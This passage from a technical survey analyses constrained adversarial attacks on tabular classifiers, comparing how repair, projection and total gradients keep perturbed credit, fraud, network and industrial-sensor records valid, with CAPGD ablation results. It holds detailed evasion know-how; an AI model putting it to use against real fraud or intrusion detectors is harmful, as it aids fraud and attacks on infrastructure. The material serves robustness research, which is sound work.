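| Dykstra's algorithm or a solver | $(0.5, -0.5)$ | 2.12 |
| Alternating projections, $v$ first | $(1, -1)$ | 2.24 |
| Constraint layer, $v$ first | $(0, 0)$ | 2.24 |
| Constraint layer, $u$ first | $(2, -2)$ | 3.00 |

Processing the features in a suitable order can help in an attack. If frozen features come first, the layer never changes them, because the original record is a valid record with those values. If a derived feature comes after all its inputs, the equality that defines it makes its lower and upper bounds identical, so clipping recomputes the feature from those inputs.

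Stoian and colleagues added the layer to five generative models. Before they did, every record that one model generated for LCLD violated at least one rule, as did more than 95% of the WiDS records from each of four models. No record violated a rule once the layer was added. The layer added at most 0.03 seconds to the time needed to generate 1,000 records in 29 of 30 comparisons, and 0.27 seconds in the other. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) presents a successor that also covers rules joined by "or".

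### Keeping the step valid or pulling it back

An attack can also avoid leaving the valid set. *ConAML* (2020) describes attacks on the sensors of industrial systems such as water networks, where physical laws link the readings. If the original readings $z$ satisfy $Az = b$, then $z + \delta$ does too for any change $\delta$ with $A\delta = 0$. ConAML divides the sensors into independent and dependent ones, keeps the gradient entries of the independent sensors, and calculates the changes to the dependent sensors from the constraints. It sets the changes to zero for sensors the attacker doesn't control.

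For inequality constraints, such as the requirement that a pipe carry at least as much water as its branches, ConAML first takes a step that ignores the constraints. If the new point violates any of them, ConAML returns to the last valid point, treats the violated constraints as equalities and tries another step. This avoids solving a quadratic program, but the result depends on which constraints the first step happened to violate.

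The choice of independent sensors also matters, as the paper's illustration shows. The rule is $2x + y = 2$, the loss is $2x^2 + 2y^2$ and the current point is $(0.4, 1.2)$, where the gradient is $(1.6, 4.8)$. If $y$ is independent, the method moves along $(-2.4, 4.8)$ and the loss rises, as the attack needs. If $x$ is independent, it moves along $(1.6, -3.2)$ and the loss falls. Projecting the gradient onto the line gives $(-1.6, 3.2)$. Moving along a projected gradient never initially lowers the loss.

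Another fast repair moves an invalid point in a straight line towards a known valid one until all the rules hold. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) uses a smooth version of this idea, with a fixed anchor point inside the valid set. In an attack, the original record is a natural anchor. If it is $(-1, -1)$ in the two-feature example, the line from $(2, 1)$ enters the valid set at $(0.2, -0.2)$. This takes one division per inequality, and moving towards the original cannot take the record out of the perturbation ball.

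However, this method can block the whole step when the original record lies on a boundary. For example, if a connection count is at its minimum and the step would lower it, the only valid point on the line is the original record. Clipping would cancel only the change to that count and keep the changes to other features. Many tabular features start on a bound, so an attack should at least clip the features before it uses this method.

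### Generative models as attacks

*Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning* (Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues, 2024) uses the constraint layer to turn generative models into attacks. The generator starts from a real record, rather than the usual random noise, and produces an altered version. Its training objective adds two terms to the model's usual loss, one that rewards fooling the target classifier and one that penalises large changes. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data Using Generative Models*, a blog post about the project, gives speed as the main advantage, since a trained generator needs only one pass per record where a gradient attack needs many steps.

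The layer works in the original units, so the system converts the generator's output back to those units, repairs it, and rescales it for the target classifier. When the layer is active during training, every conversion has to be differentiable so the gradient can pass through.

The researchers adapted four generative models and tested each without the layer, with the layer added only after training, and with the layer also active during training. They attacked three types of neural network on the URL, WiDS, Heloc (home-equity credit applications) and FSP (steel plate faults) datasets. Adding the layer after training raised the success rate in 38 of 48 cases, and including it in training did so in 37.

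Only one of the four, the generative adversarial network WGAN, clearly raised the classifiers' error rates. The table compares its success rates, in percent, against one of the networks, RLN, with those of three existing attacks, including MoEvA2, an evolutionary search that uses no gradients. The top row gives RLN's error rate on unaltered records.

| Attack | URL | WiDS | Heloc | FSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
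| None | 4 | 19 | 28 | 24 |
| WGAN without the layer | 73 | 3 | 31 | 30 |
| WGAN, layer after training | 73 | 7 | 93 | 70 |
| WGAN, layer during training | 52 | 17 | 46 | 73 |
| C-PGD | 94 | 45 | 27 | 23 |
| CAPGD | 83 | 41 | 32 | 25 |
| MoEvA2 | 86 | 45 | 99 | 92 |

On Heloc, repairing the finished outputs raised WGAN's success rate from 31% to 93%. The layer leaves valid records unchanged, so all the additional successes came from records that had been invalid. Repair at the end can work well, although it failed on the Carlini–Wagner records that Chernikova and Oprea repaired. It may have worked better on WGAN's outputs because they lie further past the decision boundary.

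Training through the layer had no consistent advantage for WGAN. Across the 12 combinations of network and dataset, it was better than adding the layer afterwards in four, worse in six and equal in two. It also took up to 4.7 times as long as training without the layer. For WGAN on WiDS, training time rose from 5 to 25 minutes. The layer changed generation time by at most 0.12 seconds. Since the extra time is mostly spent on training, the method makes most sense for attacking many records with the same classifier.

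The gradient attacks may have scored low on Heloc and FSP because they lack a repair for inequalities, but the experiment does not isolate this cause. The comparison also calls for caution because Dyrmishi and colleagues give the distance limit as 0.05 in the text and 0.5 in the results, and because their C-PGD result conflicts with another study. C-PGD succeeded on 94% of URL records in their experiment, but Simonetto and colleagues found in the same year that it hardly affected an RLN network on URL. Dyrmishi and colleagues also used a random feature order in the layer, so the layer could correct an input where recomputation would have corrected the derived feature.

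### Fast projection layers and tabular attacks

The constraint layer is not an exact projection, but other recent work builds exact ones into neural networks. The main difficulty is differentiating through them. Where the set of active rules does not change, Yang and colleagues use the matrix

$$J = I - H(H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top,$$

where the columns of $H$ are the coefficient vectors of the active rules. Multiplying a small change by $J$ removes the part that would break those rules. They prove that a version with a pseudo-inverse remains usable in training at points where the active set changes, and they test it in finance, computer vision and network design.

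*SOC-Net* (2026) handles second-order-cone constraints, which include the $L_2$ ball. Its output satisfies the constraints even if its numerical routine stops early. *HardNet++* (2026) extends the approach to nonlinear constraints through repeated local corrections.

No published tabular attack appears to use any of these layers, or Πnet. Dyrmishi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies and counted only 13 that handle frozen features, types and relations together. More recent attacks still use other operators. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) applies a mask and the instalment formula to LCLD during the attack, but lists no operator for inequalities such as the one between open and total accounts. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* uses CaFA's logic solver, and *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) leaves relations between features to future work.

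CTU-13 would be a good dataset for testing a fast projection, because CAPGD failed against every network there. In the same experiments by Simonetto and colleagues, MoEvA2 reduced TabNet's robust accuracy from 96.1% to zero under the same distance limit, so valid adversarial records exist within that limit. Projecting every CAPGD step onto the 360 relations would show whether the attack fails because it leaves the valid set or because the gradient points in the wrong direction.

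## How repair changes the direction and size of a step

A gradient attack computes its step before it repairs the record. The repair can cancel the progress the step made, or leave the model more confident in the correct answer than before the step. It can also push the record out of the perturbation ball.

### Partial and total gradients

Suppose a record has three features, $a$, $b$ and $c$, which all start at 0 and must satisfy $c = a + b$. The attack tries to raise the loss $a - 2c$. The partial gradient treats the features as independent, so it is $(1, 0, -2)$. With a step size of 0.1, the attack moves to $(0.1, 0, -0.2)$, where the loss is 0.5. This record breaks the rule, so the repair recomputes $c$ as 0.1. The loss is now $0.1 - 0.2 = -0.1$, which is below its starting value of 0. Each further step and repair lowers it by another 0.1.

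Raising $a$ by one unit adds 1 to the loss directly, but it also raises $c$ by one unit, which subtracts 2. The partial gradient leaves out this second effect. To include it, we substitute the rule into the loss before differentiating, which gives the total gradient. The loss becomes $a - 2(a + b) = -a - 2b$, and its gradient on $(a, b)$ is $(-1, -2)$. A step of 0.1 gives $a = -0.1$ and $b = -0.2$, recomputing $c$ gives $-0.3$, and the loss rises by 0.5.

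In general, let $u$ be the free features and $v = \psi(u)$ the derived ones. Let $g_u$ and $g_v$ be the entries of the partial gradient for each group, and let $D$ be the matrix of slopes of $\psi$. The total gradient is

$$g_{\text{total}} = g_u + D^\top g_v .$$

A small step of size $\eta$ along $g_u$, followed by recomputation, changes the loss by about $\eta\, g_u^\top g_{\text{total}}$. The loss therefore falls when $g_u$ and $g_{\text{total}}$ are more than 90 degrees apart. This cannot happen if the model ignores the derived features, because then $g_v = 0$ and the two gradients are equal. It is more likely when the model relies heavily on totals and ratios.

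The same thing can happen with the loan of 10,000 at 1% over 36 months. With all features scaled from 0 to 1, the instalment rises by 1 for each unit of loan amount and falls by about 0.28 for each unit of term. Suppose the partial gradient is 0.3 for the amount, 0 for the term and −0.5 for the instalment. Following it would raise the amount and leave the term unchanged. The total gradient is $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$ for the amount and $0.28 \times 0.5 = 0.14$ for the term, so the attack should lower the amount and lengthen the term.

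Computing the total gradient takes little extra code if the formulas are differentiable. The attack keeps only the free features as variables, computes the derived features from them, and passes the complete record to the model. Automatic differentiation then returns the total gradient in one backward pass.

Some published attacks don't use the total gradient. *ConAML*, the attack on industrial sensors, uses the partial gradient for its independent sensors, which is why the step in its own example moves away from the attack's goal when $x$ is independent. With the total gradient, the step would be $(-8, 16)$ if $x$ is independent and $(-2, 4)$ if $y$ is. These steps point in the same direction, and the algorithm's scaling by the largest entry would make them identical.

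Dyrmishi and colleagues classified 13 of 19 gradient attacks on tabular data as adaptations of image methods, and concluded that small changes to existing attacks might often be enough. Switching to the total gradient is a small change, but an attack that recomputes dependent features without making this change can move in the wrong direction.

### Gain per unit of distance

A third option is to project the partial gradient $(1, 0, -2)$ onto the plane $c = a + b$. This removes the component perpendicular to the plane and leaves $(0, -1, -1)$. The table compares the three steps, measuring distance by the $L_2$ norm over all three features.

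| Step of size 0.1 | Change in $(a, b, c)$ | Change in loss | Distance | Gain per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial gradient, then recomputation | $(0.1, 0, 0.1)$ | −0.1 | 0.14 | −0.71 |
| Total gradient | $(-0.1, -0.2, -0.3)$ | +0.5 | 0.37 | 1.34 |
| Projected gradient | $(0, -0.1, -0.1)$ | +0.2 | 0.14 | 1.41 |

The total gradient gains more in one step only because it moves farther. Per unit of distance, the projected gradient gains slightly more, and no other direction in the plane gains more than it does. The two gradients differ because changing $c$ also uses up part of $\varepsilon$, which the total gradient does not account for. Multiplying the total gradient by $(I + D^\top D)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, corrects for this. In the example, this turns $(-1, -2)$ into $(0, -1)$, which is the projected gradient's move in $a$ and $b$.

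The ranking changes if the distance limit covers only the features that an attacker sets directly. The total gradient then gains 0.5 over a distance of 0.22, or 2.24 per unit, while the projected gradient gains 2 per unit. Which gradient is better therefore depends on what $\varepsilon$ is meant to limit. It makes sense to count only the free features if $\varepsilon$ limits the attacker's effort, and all features if it limits how unusual the record is as a model input.

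### The reduced-gradient method

In optimisation, the total gradient is called the reduced gradient. Philip Wolfe developed the reduced gradient method for linear constraints in the early 1960s, and Jean Abadie and Jacques Carpentier extended it to nonlinear ones in 1969. The method solves the constraints for some variables, called basic variables, and follows the reduced gradient in the rest. When a basic variable reaches a bound, the method makes a different variable basic and continues. An attack can do the same when a derived feature reaches its bound, instead of clipping the feature and violating its formula.

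The choice of basic variable also affects the direction. If $a$ is the derived feature in the example, so that $a = c - b$, the loss becomes $-b - c$ and a step of 0.1 moves the record by $(0, -0.1, -0.1)$. If $b$ is derived instead, the same step size moves it by $(0.1, -0.3, -0.2)$. Both moves raise the loss, as a small enough step along the total gradient always does.

LCSA, the attack that learns the dependencies between features, comes closest to using the total gradient. Zhou and colleagues showed that each feature's gradient in LCSA is its own partial gradient plus the gradients of all the features it influences, each multiplied by the strength of the influence. A feature that the model doesn't use can therefore receive a useful gradient. Unlike the total gradient, LCSA also gives each derived feature a change of its own. In the example, its update would be $(-1, -2, -2)$. With a step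 of 0.1, $c$ would end up at −0.5 instead of −0.3 after the changes in $a$ and $b$ are passed on to it. LCSA relies on a penalty to limit such deviations, but for an exact rule, setting the derived feature's own change to zero would be simpler.

The LCSA paper argues that this mechanism helps the attack escape local optima, but its proof does not establish that. The matrix that converts the ordinary gradient into LCSA's is triangular with ones on its diagonal, so it always has an inverse. LCSA's gradient is therefore zero exactly where the ordinary gradient is zero. It points in a different direction everywhere else, but the attack can still get stuck at the same points.

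Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of LCSA to see what each contributed. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. The fifth dataset contains 24,222 features of harmless and malicious programs.

| Version | URL | LCLD | WiDS | CTU-13 | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LCSA | 10.3 | 11.7 | 38.4 | 58.0 | 89.6 |
| Identity gradients for categories | 15.2 | 16.9 | 43.8 | 64.1 | 91.8 |
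| PGD without learned dependencies | 23.3 | 31.5 | 66.4 | 93.1 | 94.2 |

Removing the dependencies weakened the attack on every dataset, most of all on CTU-13. But it also lowered the share of outputs that passed LCSA's own plausibility test from at least 96% to between 56% and 74%, and the evaluation counts outputs that fail this test as robust. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of a better direction from the effect of producing more records that pass the test.

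### Why the penalty gives no help after recomputation

The penalty terms in C-PGD and CAPGD usually do not correct the partial gradient after recomputation. The penalty $|c - a - b|$ is then exactly zero, and automatic differentiation software normally assigns the absolute value a slope of zero at that point. The next step therefore uses $(1, 0, -2)$ again, and recomputation reverses it again. A squared penalty has the same problem, since its slope is also zero when the rule holds.

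Rounding errors can determine the direction of the attack. If $c$ ends up a billionth below $a + b$, the penalty is negligible but its gradient is still full size, and the combined gradient becomes $(0, -1, -1)$. After recomputation, the next step raises the loss by 0.2. If $c$ is a billionth too high, the combined gradient is $(2, 1, -3)$ and the loss falls by 0.4. A small tolerance in the penalty prevents this, as long as it is larger than the rounding error.

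In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues used the gradient for rules with convex penalties and repair for the others. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues defined CAPGD's loss as a sum of penalties over all the rules, including those that CAPGD also repairs. The penalties for repaired rules do no harm apart from the rounding problem, but they do not guide the inputs of a derived feature.

Penalties for the remaining rules still affect the direction, sometimes too much. On CTU-13, when constraints are ignored in scoring, plain PGD fooled the 2021 network on every record and C-PGD on only 17.57%. C-PGD also produced no valid adversarial examples. Simonetto and colleagues attributed C-PGD's poor results to its 360 penalty terms, whose gradients often point in different or opposite directions.

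### Momentum and the best point so far

CAPGD adds momentum, which means that each update includes part of the previous movement. Its update before projection and repair is

$$x^{k} + 0.75\,(z^{k+1} - x^{k}) + 0.25\,(x^{k} - x^{k-1}),$$

where $z^{k+1}$ is the result of an ordinary gradient step projected onto the ball. The last term is the difference between two points that the attack has usually already repaired, so it records where the attack actually went and not where the gradient pointed. For linear equalities, this is an advantage. The difference between two valid records satisfies the same equalities with zero on the right-hand side, so the momentum term does not break them.

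But momentum does not correct a reversed step. In the example, the attack has moved from $(0, 0, 0)$ to $(0.1, 0, 0.1)$. The momentum term adds 0.025 to $a$, the gradient adds 0.075, and the next repaired record is $(0.2, 0, 0.2)$ with a loss of −0.2. CAPGD halves its step size when progress stalls, but a shorter step in the wrong direction still lowers the loss. Momentum also does not help change a whole-number feature that rounding returns to its old value at every iteration, because the difference between successive repaired values is zero.

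CAPGD returns the point with the highest penalised loss it has evaluated, so if every repaired step has a lower penalised loss than the original record, it can return that record unchanged. An evaluator would count that as robustness. CAPGD can also choose the wrong point. Suppose a two-class model misclassifies any record whose loss exceeds 0.69. One point is valid and has a loss of 0.9, so it is a successful attack. A later point has a loss of 1.5 and a penalty of 0.4 for violating a constraint that CAPGD cannot repair. Its penalised loss is 1.1, so CAPGD replaces the successful record with an invalid one.

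A related problem arises at the first step, because the printed CAPGD algorithm does not repair the first point before comparing it with the original. In the three-feature example, that point is $(0.1, 0, -0.2)$, with a loss of 0.5, a penalty of 0.3 and a score of 0.2. If no later point scores higher, repairing the final output changes it to $(0.1, 0, 0.1)$, whose loss of −0.1 is worse than the original's. Repairing each point before scoring it, and saving any point that passes the full validity check and fools the model, avoids this problem. LCSA similarly converts a copy of the record to definite categories at every iteration and saves the copy only if it fools the model and passes the plausibility test.

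### Repairing before or after the ball projection

The 2021 formula for C-PGD applies repair before the ball projection, while CAPGD applies it after. But when Simonetto and colleagues described C-PGD again in 2024, they put the projection first, as in CAPGD, so anyone reproducing C-PGD has to choose which version to follow.

Suppose the original record is $(0.3, 0.2, 0.5)$, the $L_2$ limit is 0.1, and a step raises $a$ to 0.4. The new point is on the edge of the ball. CAPGD projects first, which leaves the point unchanged, and then recomputation raises $c$ to 0.6. The record is valid but lies 0.141 from the original, so the final check rejects it. C-PGD recomputes $c$ first, and the projection then shrinks the changes in $a$ and $c$ to 0.071 each, so the result satisfies both the rule and the distance limit.

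C-PGD's order works here because the $L_2$ projection shrinks all changes by the same factor, which preserves linear equalities. The $L_\infty$ projection clips each feature separately, so it can break them. Suppose the limit is 0.1 per feature and the attack raises both $a$ and $b$ by 0.1. Recomputation raises $c$ from 0.5 to 0.7, then clipping lowers it to 0.6, and the rule no longer holds. CAPGD's order leaves $c$ at 0.7, which is outside the ball. Neither order gives an acceptable record, although some exist, such as $(0.35, 0.25, 0.6)$.

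The excess distance grows with the number of inputs. Suppose $c$ is the sum of $k$ features, and the attack has changed those features by a total $L_2$ distance of $\varepsilon$ without changing $c$. Recomputation changes $c$ by the sum of the $k$ changes. That sum is largest when all the changes are equal. Each is then $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$, so $c$ changes by $\varepsilon\sqrt{k}$ and the new distance is

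$$\sqrt{\varepsilon^2 + k\varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{k+1} .$$

With eight inputs to a total, repair can move a record from the edge of the ball to three times the allowed distance. The effect is larger when one total feeds into another. If $x_3 = x_1 + x_2$ and $x_5 = x_3 + x_4$, changing the three free inputs can move the record to 2.36 times the limit, compared with twice the limit for a single sum of three inputs.

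TabularBench may allow for some of this. Its *Attacks* documentation page lists a CAPGD setting called `eps_margin`, with a default of 0.05, and describes it only as a "margin for epsilon". For the combined attack CAA, which runs CAPGD and then MoEvA2, the function definition gives a default of 0.01 but the description below it gives 0.05. If a margin of 0.05 means that the attack runs with 95% of $\varepsilon$, it covers rounding errors and derived features that change very little. For a derived feature with one free input, it covers a slope of at most 0.33 under the $L_2$ norm. The scaled instalment has a slope of 1 and would need a margin of 29%, while a sum of eight features would need 67%. Such large margins would also restrict steps that involve no derived features, so it is better to correct the distance after the repair.

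### Shrinking toward the original

If a repaired record $x'$ is too far from the original $x$, the attack can move it back along a straight line:

$$x'' = x + s\,(x' - x), \qquad s = \frac{\varepsilon}{\|x' - x\|} .$$

The distance is now exactly $\varepsilon$ in whichever norm the attack uses. If the valid set is convex, $x''$ is also valid, because a convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Bounds, linear equalities and linear inequalities define convex sets. In the worst case for the sum of eight features, $s$ is one third, so every feature keeps a third of its change. The attack must then run the model again, because the shorter change may no longer cause a wrong prediction.

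When the rule linking the features is curved, the attack has to search for the scale $s$, because a record partway between two valid records may be invalid. Suppose the attack changes the loan from 10,000 over 36 months to 12,000 over 48 months, and the repair lowers the instalment from 332.14 to 316.01. Halfway between the two records, the amount is 11,000, the term is 42 months and the instalment is 324.07, but the correct instalment for that loan is 322.03. The attack should shrink only the changes to the free features, recompute the instalment, measure the distance and adjust $s$ until the record is within the distance limit.

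This search always has a solution if the formula is continuous, because $s = 0$ gives the original record and the distance changes gradually from there. Ten halvings of the search interval determine $s$ to within about a thousandth. FENCE uses a coarser version that only halves the step. Each round evaluates the formulas but not the model, so the search adds little time. If the distance does not always increase with $s$, the search may miss the largest acceptable value, but it still ends inside the ball as long as it keeps the last value of $s$ that fitted.

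Sets of whole numbers or categories are not convex either. Halving a change from "rent" to "mortgage" gives half of each, which is not a valid category. The attack can keep the new category and shrink only the numerical changes, or restore the old category if the switch alone exceeds $\varepsilon$. For whole numbers, it has to round and then recompute the derived features before it measures the distance, because rounding an input toward its original value can increase the change in a derived feature. For example, a longer term offsets the effect of a larger loan on the instalment, and rounding the term down removes part of that offset.

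### Pipelines without usable gradients

The total gradient requires a slope for every formula, but rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, and a count of recent transactions changes only in jumps. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner faced a similar problem with image classifiers whose defences included steps that block gradients. They ran the real function forwards but replaced it with a differentiable approximation when computing the gradient. If the function's output is close to its input, the simplest approximation is the identity, which passes the gradient through unchanged.

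Approximating the repair by the identity when differentiating works for rounding, because 36 is close to 36.4, but not for recomputation. An attack that repairs a record and then takes the partial gradient at the repaired point in effect makes this approximation. In the three-feature example, that gives $(1, 0, -2)$, the gradient that moved the attack away from its goal. Differentiating through the recomputation gives $(-1, -2, 0)$, which is the total gradient with a zero for the overwritten feature. Differentiating through the projection onto the plane gives the projected gradient.

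Zhou and colleagues tested identity gradients for categorical features. LCSA normally feeds the model a weighted mixture of the categories' embeddings, such as 70% "rent" and 30% "mortgage", so the gradient is exact for that mixture. LCSA with identity gradients was 2 to 6 percentage points weaker on all five datasets, but still stronger than PGD without the learned dependencies.

Approximate gradients can also make a defence look stronger than it is. The 2021 defence with extra binary features reduced C-PGD's success on LCLD to zero, but MoEvA2, which needs no gradients, still succeeded on 80.43% of the loans, down from 97.48%. Most of the apparent protection against C-PGD therefore came from weaknesses in the attack. On CTU-13, however, MoEvA2's success fell from 100% to zero, so the added rules also protected against an attack that doesn't use gradients.

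If neither a formula nor a simple approximation is available, a learned model can stand in for the pipeline. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) uses such models for credit card fraud. The data included about 34 million online transactions from a payment network, with about 250 engineered features. Many of these features are profiles, which summarise other transactions, such as the number of payments by the same card in the last 24 hours. An attacker can delay a payment but cannot directly change that count from 5 to 12, because seven more payments would have to fall within the same period.

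Some profiles can be updated exactly. If a card has spent 1,200 in the last hour, and the attack lowers the current payment from 100 to 50, the total becomes 1,150. The update is harder when the attack shifts a payment in time, because this changes which transactions belong to the group. For large groups, such as a shop's monthly sales, Melo and colleagues looked up the average value of the profile at the new time. For small groups, they moved transactions by between one minute and one week and trained regression models to predict the exact profile values. They dropped the profiles that these models predicted badly and found no significant loss in the fraud classifier's performance.

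The attack used the predictions to update records and did not pass gradients through them. Both the regression models and the classifier are collections of decision trees, whose gradients are zero almost everywhere. The attack tried out changes and kept those that lowered the fraud score. Trying every feature and picking the best change at each step worked better than random search under nearly all cost limits. Only changes to raw features counted toward the cost (for example, 3 points for changing network details and 33 for replacing the card number), so updating the profiles could not push an attack over its limit.

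A gradient attack could replace the regression trees with a neural network and differentiate through it. The network would need accurate slopes, which good predictions do not guarantee. If the pipeline has few raw inputs, the attack could instead change each one slightly, rerun the pipeline and measure the effect. The change must be large enough to affect the output, since moving a payment by a second will rarely alter a daily count. In either case, the real pipeline should produce the final record. Otherwise the attack may succeed only because of errors in the learned model.

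### What convergence theory guarantees

Projection has a guarantee that other repairs lack. Let $x$ be the current valid record, $g$ the gradient and $y = x + \eta g$ the point after an unrepaired step. Projection returns the valid point $x^+$ nearest to $y$. Since $x$ is also valid, $x^+$ is at least as close to $y$ as $x$ is:

$$\|x^+ - y\|^2 \le \|x - y\|^2 .$$

Substituting $y = x + \eta g$ and rearranging gives

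$$g^\top (x^+ - x) \ge \frac{\|x^+ - x\|^2}{2\eta} .$$

The left side is the change in the loss that the gradient predicts, so it is positive whenever the record moves. The actual loss does not fall either if the step is small enough for this prediction to be sufficiently accurate. If the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, any $\eta$ up to $1/M$ is small enough. The argument does not require a convex set, so it also applies to whole numbers and categories, provided that the attack finds the nearest point that satisfies all the constraints, including the ball.

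Any other repair has the same guarantee if it returns a point at least as close to $y$ as $x$ is. Recomputation often returns a point farther away. In the example, $y = (0.1, 0, -0.2)$ is 0.22 from the starting record but 0.3 from the repaired one. A smaller step does not help, because both distances shrink in proportion. Results that allow approximate projections usually require the error to become small relative to the step, but here the error stays as large as the step.

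An attack that combines the partial gradient with recomputation may not converge. Take the loss $bd - ac$ with the rules $c = b$ and $d = a$. Every valid record has a loss of zero, yet the partial gradient on $(a, b)$ is $(-b, a)$, which is always perpendicular to $(a, b)$. The attack spirals slowly outwards around the origin and never changes the loss. The attack can also stop too early. If the model uses only a feature $c$ that is computed from both $a$ and $b$, the partial gradient on $a$ and $b$ is zero and recomputation undoes every step on $c$, even though changing either input would help.

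The total gradient avoids these problems because the attack is then ordinary gradient ascent on a function of the free features, and recomputation only fills in the rest of the record. Standard theory applies if the formulas and the model are smooth, and bounds on the free features require only clipping. Recomputation also works after a projected gradient step. If the rule is curved, such a step leaves the valid set by a distance proportional to the square of the step's length, so a small step needs an even smaller correction. A map with this property is called a retraction in the theory of optimisation on curved surfaces, and the convergence results of that theory cover this case.

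The guarantee for projection applies to steps along the gradient, but not to the sign steps of $L_\infty$ attacks. Suppose the rule is $3u + v + w = 0$, the record starts at zero and the gradient is $(1, 0.01, 0.01)$. A sign step of 0.1 gives $(0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$. The $L_2$ projection onto the rule is $(-0.036, 0.055, 0.055)$, and the loss falls by 0.035. The sign step changes all three features equally, although $u$ affects the loss most, and the projection then reverses the change in $u$ because $u$ has the largest coefficient in the rule. This cannot happen with a single sum such as $c = a + b$, where all coefficients have the same size, but it can happen with ratios and unit conversions. Projecting the gradient first and choosing the step afterwards avoids the problem.

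Real attacks use large steps on networks that are not smooth, so even an exact projection can lower the loss. Attack software can detect this by recording the loss before and after each repair. If steps repeatedly raise the loss and repairs then reduce it to below its value before the step, the attack needs a different gradient, and more iterations will not help.

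## What repair at every step adds to attack success

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues removed repair from CAPGD's iterations and ran the attack again on four datasets. The attack became weaker on LCLD and stayed the same on the other three. This appears to be the only published test that isolates the effect of repair during a gradient attack on tabular data.

### How CAPGD works

CAPGD runs once from the original record and once from a random point in the ball. Each iteration takes a gradient step with momentum, projects the result onto the ball and recomputes the derived features. The attack keeps the record with the highest penalised loss.

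The step size $\eta$ starts at $2\varepsilon$. At fixed checkpoints, CAPGD halves $\eta$ if the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint, or if $\eta$ did not change at the previous checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.

With ten iterations, the published formula puts the checkpoints at iterations 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. They are so close together that one step that doesn't raise the loss is enough to halve the step size $\eta$. CAPGD measures the loss after the repair, so a repair that reverses a step's progress also shortens the steps that follow.

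### Removing one component at a time

The experiment used ten iterations, an $L_2$ limit of 0.5 and five random seeds. It covered five neural network architectures for tabular data: TabTransformer, RLN, VIME, STG and TabNet. Each variant of CAPGD lacked one component. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Network | Before attack | Full CAPGD | No repair in iterations | No original start | No random start | No adaptive step |
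|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 38.3 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 44.4 |
| LCLD | RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| LCLD | VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 17.9 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| LCLD | STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 59.4 | 58.0 | 56.5 | 59.7 |
| LCLD | TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 30.4 | 33.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 |
| URL | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 11.8 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
| URL | RLN | 94.4 | 12.6 | 12.7 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 30.2 |
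| URL | VIME | 92.5 | 56.3 | 56.3 | 58.1 | 56.9 | 65.2 |
| URL | STG | 93.3 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 73.4 | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| URL | TabNet | 93.4 | 19.3 | 19.2 | 27.6 | 29.7 | 34.4 |
| WiDS | TabTransformer | 75.5 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 54.7 | 53.3 | 64.9 |
| WiDS | RLN | 77.5 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 66.3 | 63.7 | 72.3 |
| WiDS | VIME | 72.3 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 55.6 | 54.1 | 62.9 |
| WiDS | STG | 77.6 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 68.9 | 67.6 | 74.0 |
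| WiDS | TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 20.7 | 17.5 | 42.3 |

On CTU-13, the fourth dataset, no version of CAPGD fooled any network on a single record.

On LCLD, leaving out repair during the iterations raised robust accuracy by 3.9 to 24.1 points, or 11.9 on average. Leaving out any other component had a smaller average effect, with increases of 9.2 points for the original start, 4.9 for the adaptive step and 4.5 for the random start. Repair had little effect against RLN, partly because the attack succeeds on nearly every loan even without it. Against TabNet, leaving out repair reduced the number of successful attacks by 39%.

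On URL and WiDS, leaving out repair changed robust accuracy by at most 0.2 points, which is within the random variation between runs. The adaptive step was the most useful component on both datasets, lowering robust accuracy by an average of 13.6 points on URL and 16.0 on WiDS.

Repair could also prevent some successes, since it can reverse a step. Simonetto and colleagues compared the records on which each variant succeeded, pooling all datasets, networks and seeds. Of the records on which either full CAPGD or the variant without repair in the iterations succeeded, full CAPGD succeeded on 99% and the variant on 93%. So repair made about 7% of these successes possible and prevented only about 1%, although an attack that followed the total gradient might have gained more from the same repair.

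The confidence intervals in this experiment are narrow, at most ±0.7 points for the variant without repair during the iterations, but they cover only the randomness of the attack. All the intervals shrink to zero without the random start, so the experiment must have used the same trained networks for every seed. Another TabTransformer trained on the same loans could give a different result.

### Why only LCLD showed an effect

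CAPGD's repair covers only equalities of the form $f = \psi$, such as LCLD's instalment formula, so it does not repair the published URL relations. Simonetto and colleagues describe the WiDS relations only as linear. The WiDS data include patients' highest and lowest vital-sign readings, so many of these relations probably require a minimum to be no greater than a maximum.

If a dataset has no equality of the right form, recomputation leaves every record unchanged, so CAPGD is the same attack with or without it. The results on URL and WiDS are consistent with this. They are not evidence that a repair for inequalities, such as a projection, would be useless there.

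The size of the effect on LCLD also depends on whether the weaker variant repaired its examples at the end. TabularBench has separate settings for repair during the iterations and repair at the end. The paper describes the variant as CAPGD without repair "at each iteration", which matches switching off only the first setting, but it does not report the second.

The results suggest that CAPGD kept its final repair when repair was removed from its iterations. Without repair in its iterations, it still lowered RLN's accuracy on LCLD from 68.3% to 5.3% with valid records. Simonetto and colleagues point out that optimisation alone does not make equalities hold exactly, so an attack with no repair at all would be unlikely to succeed so often, unless it happened to leave most of the features in these equalities unchanged.

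If so, the experiment compares repair at every step with a single repair at the end, so the 11.9 points measure the benefit of repairing early. The benefit of repairing at all could be much larger.

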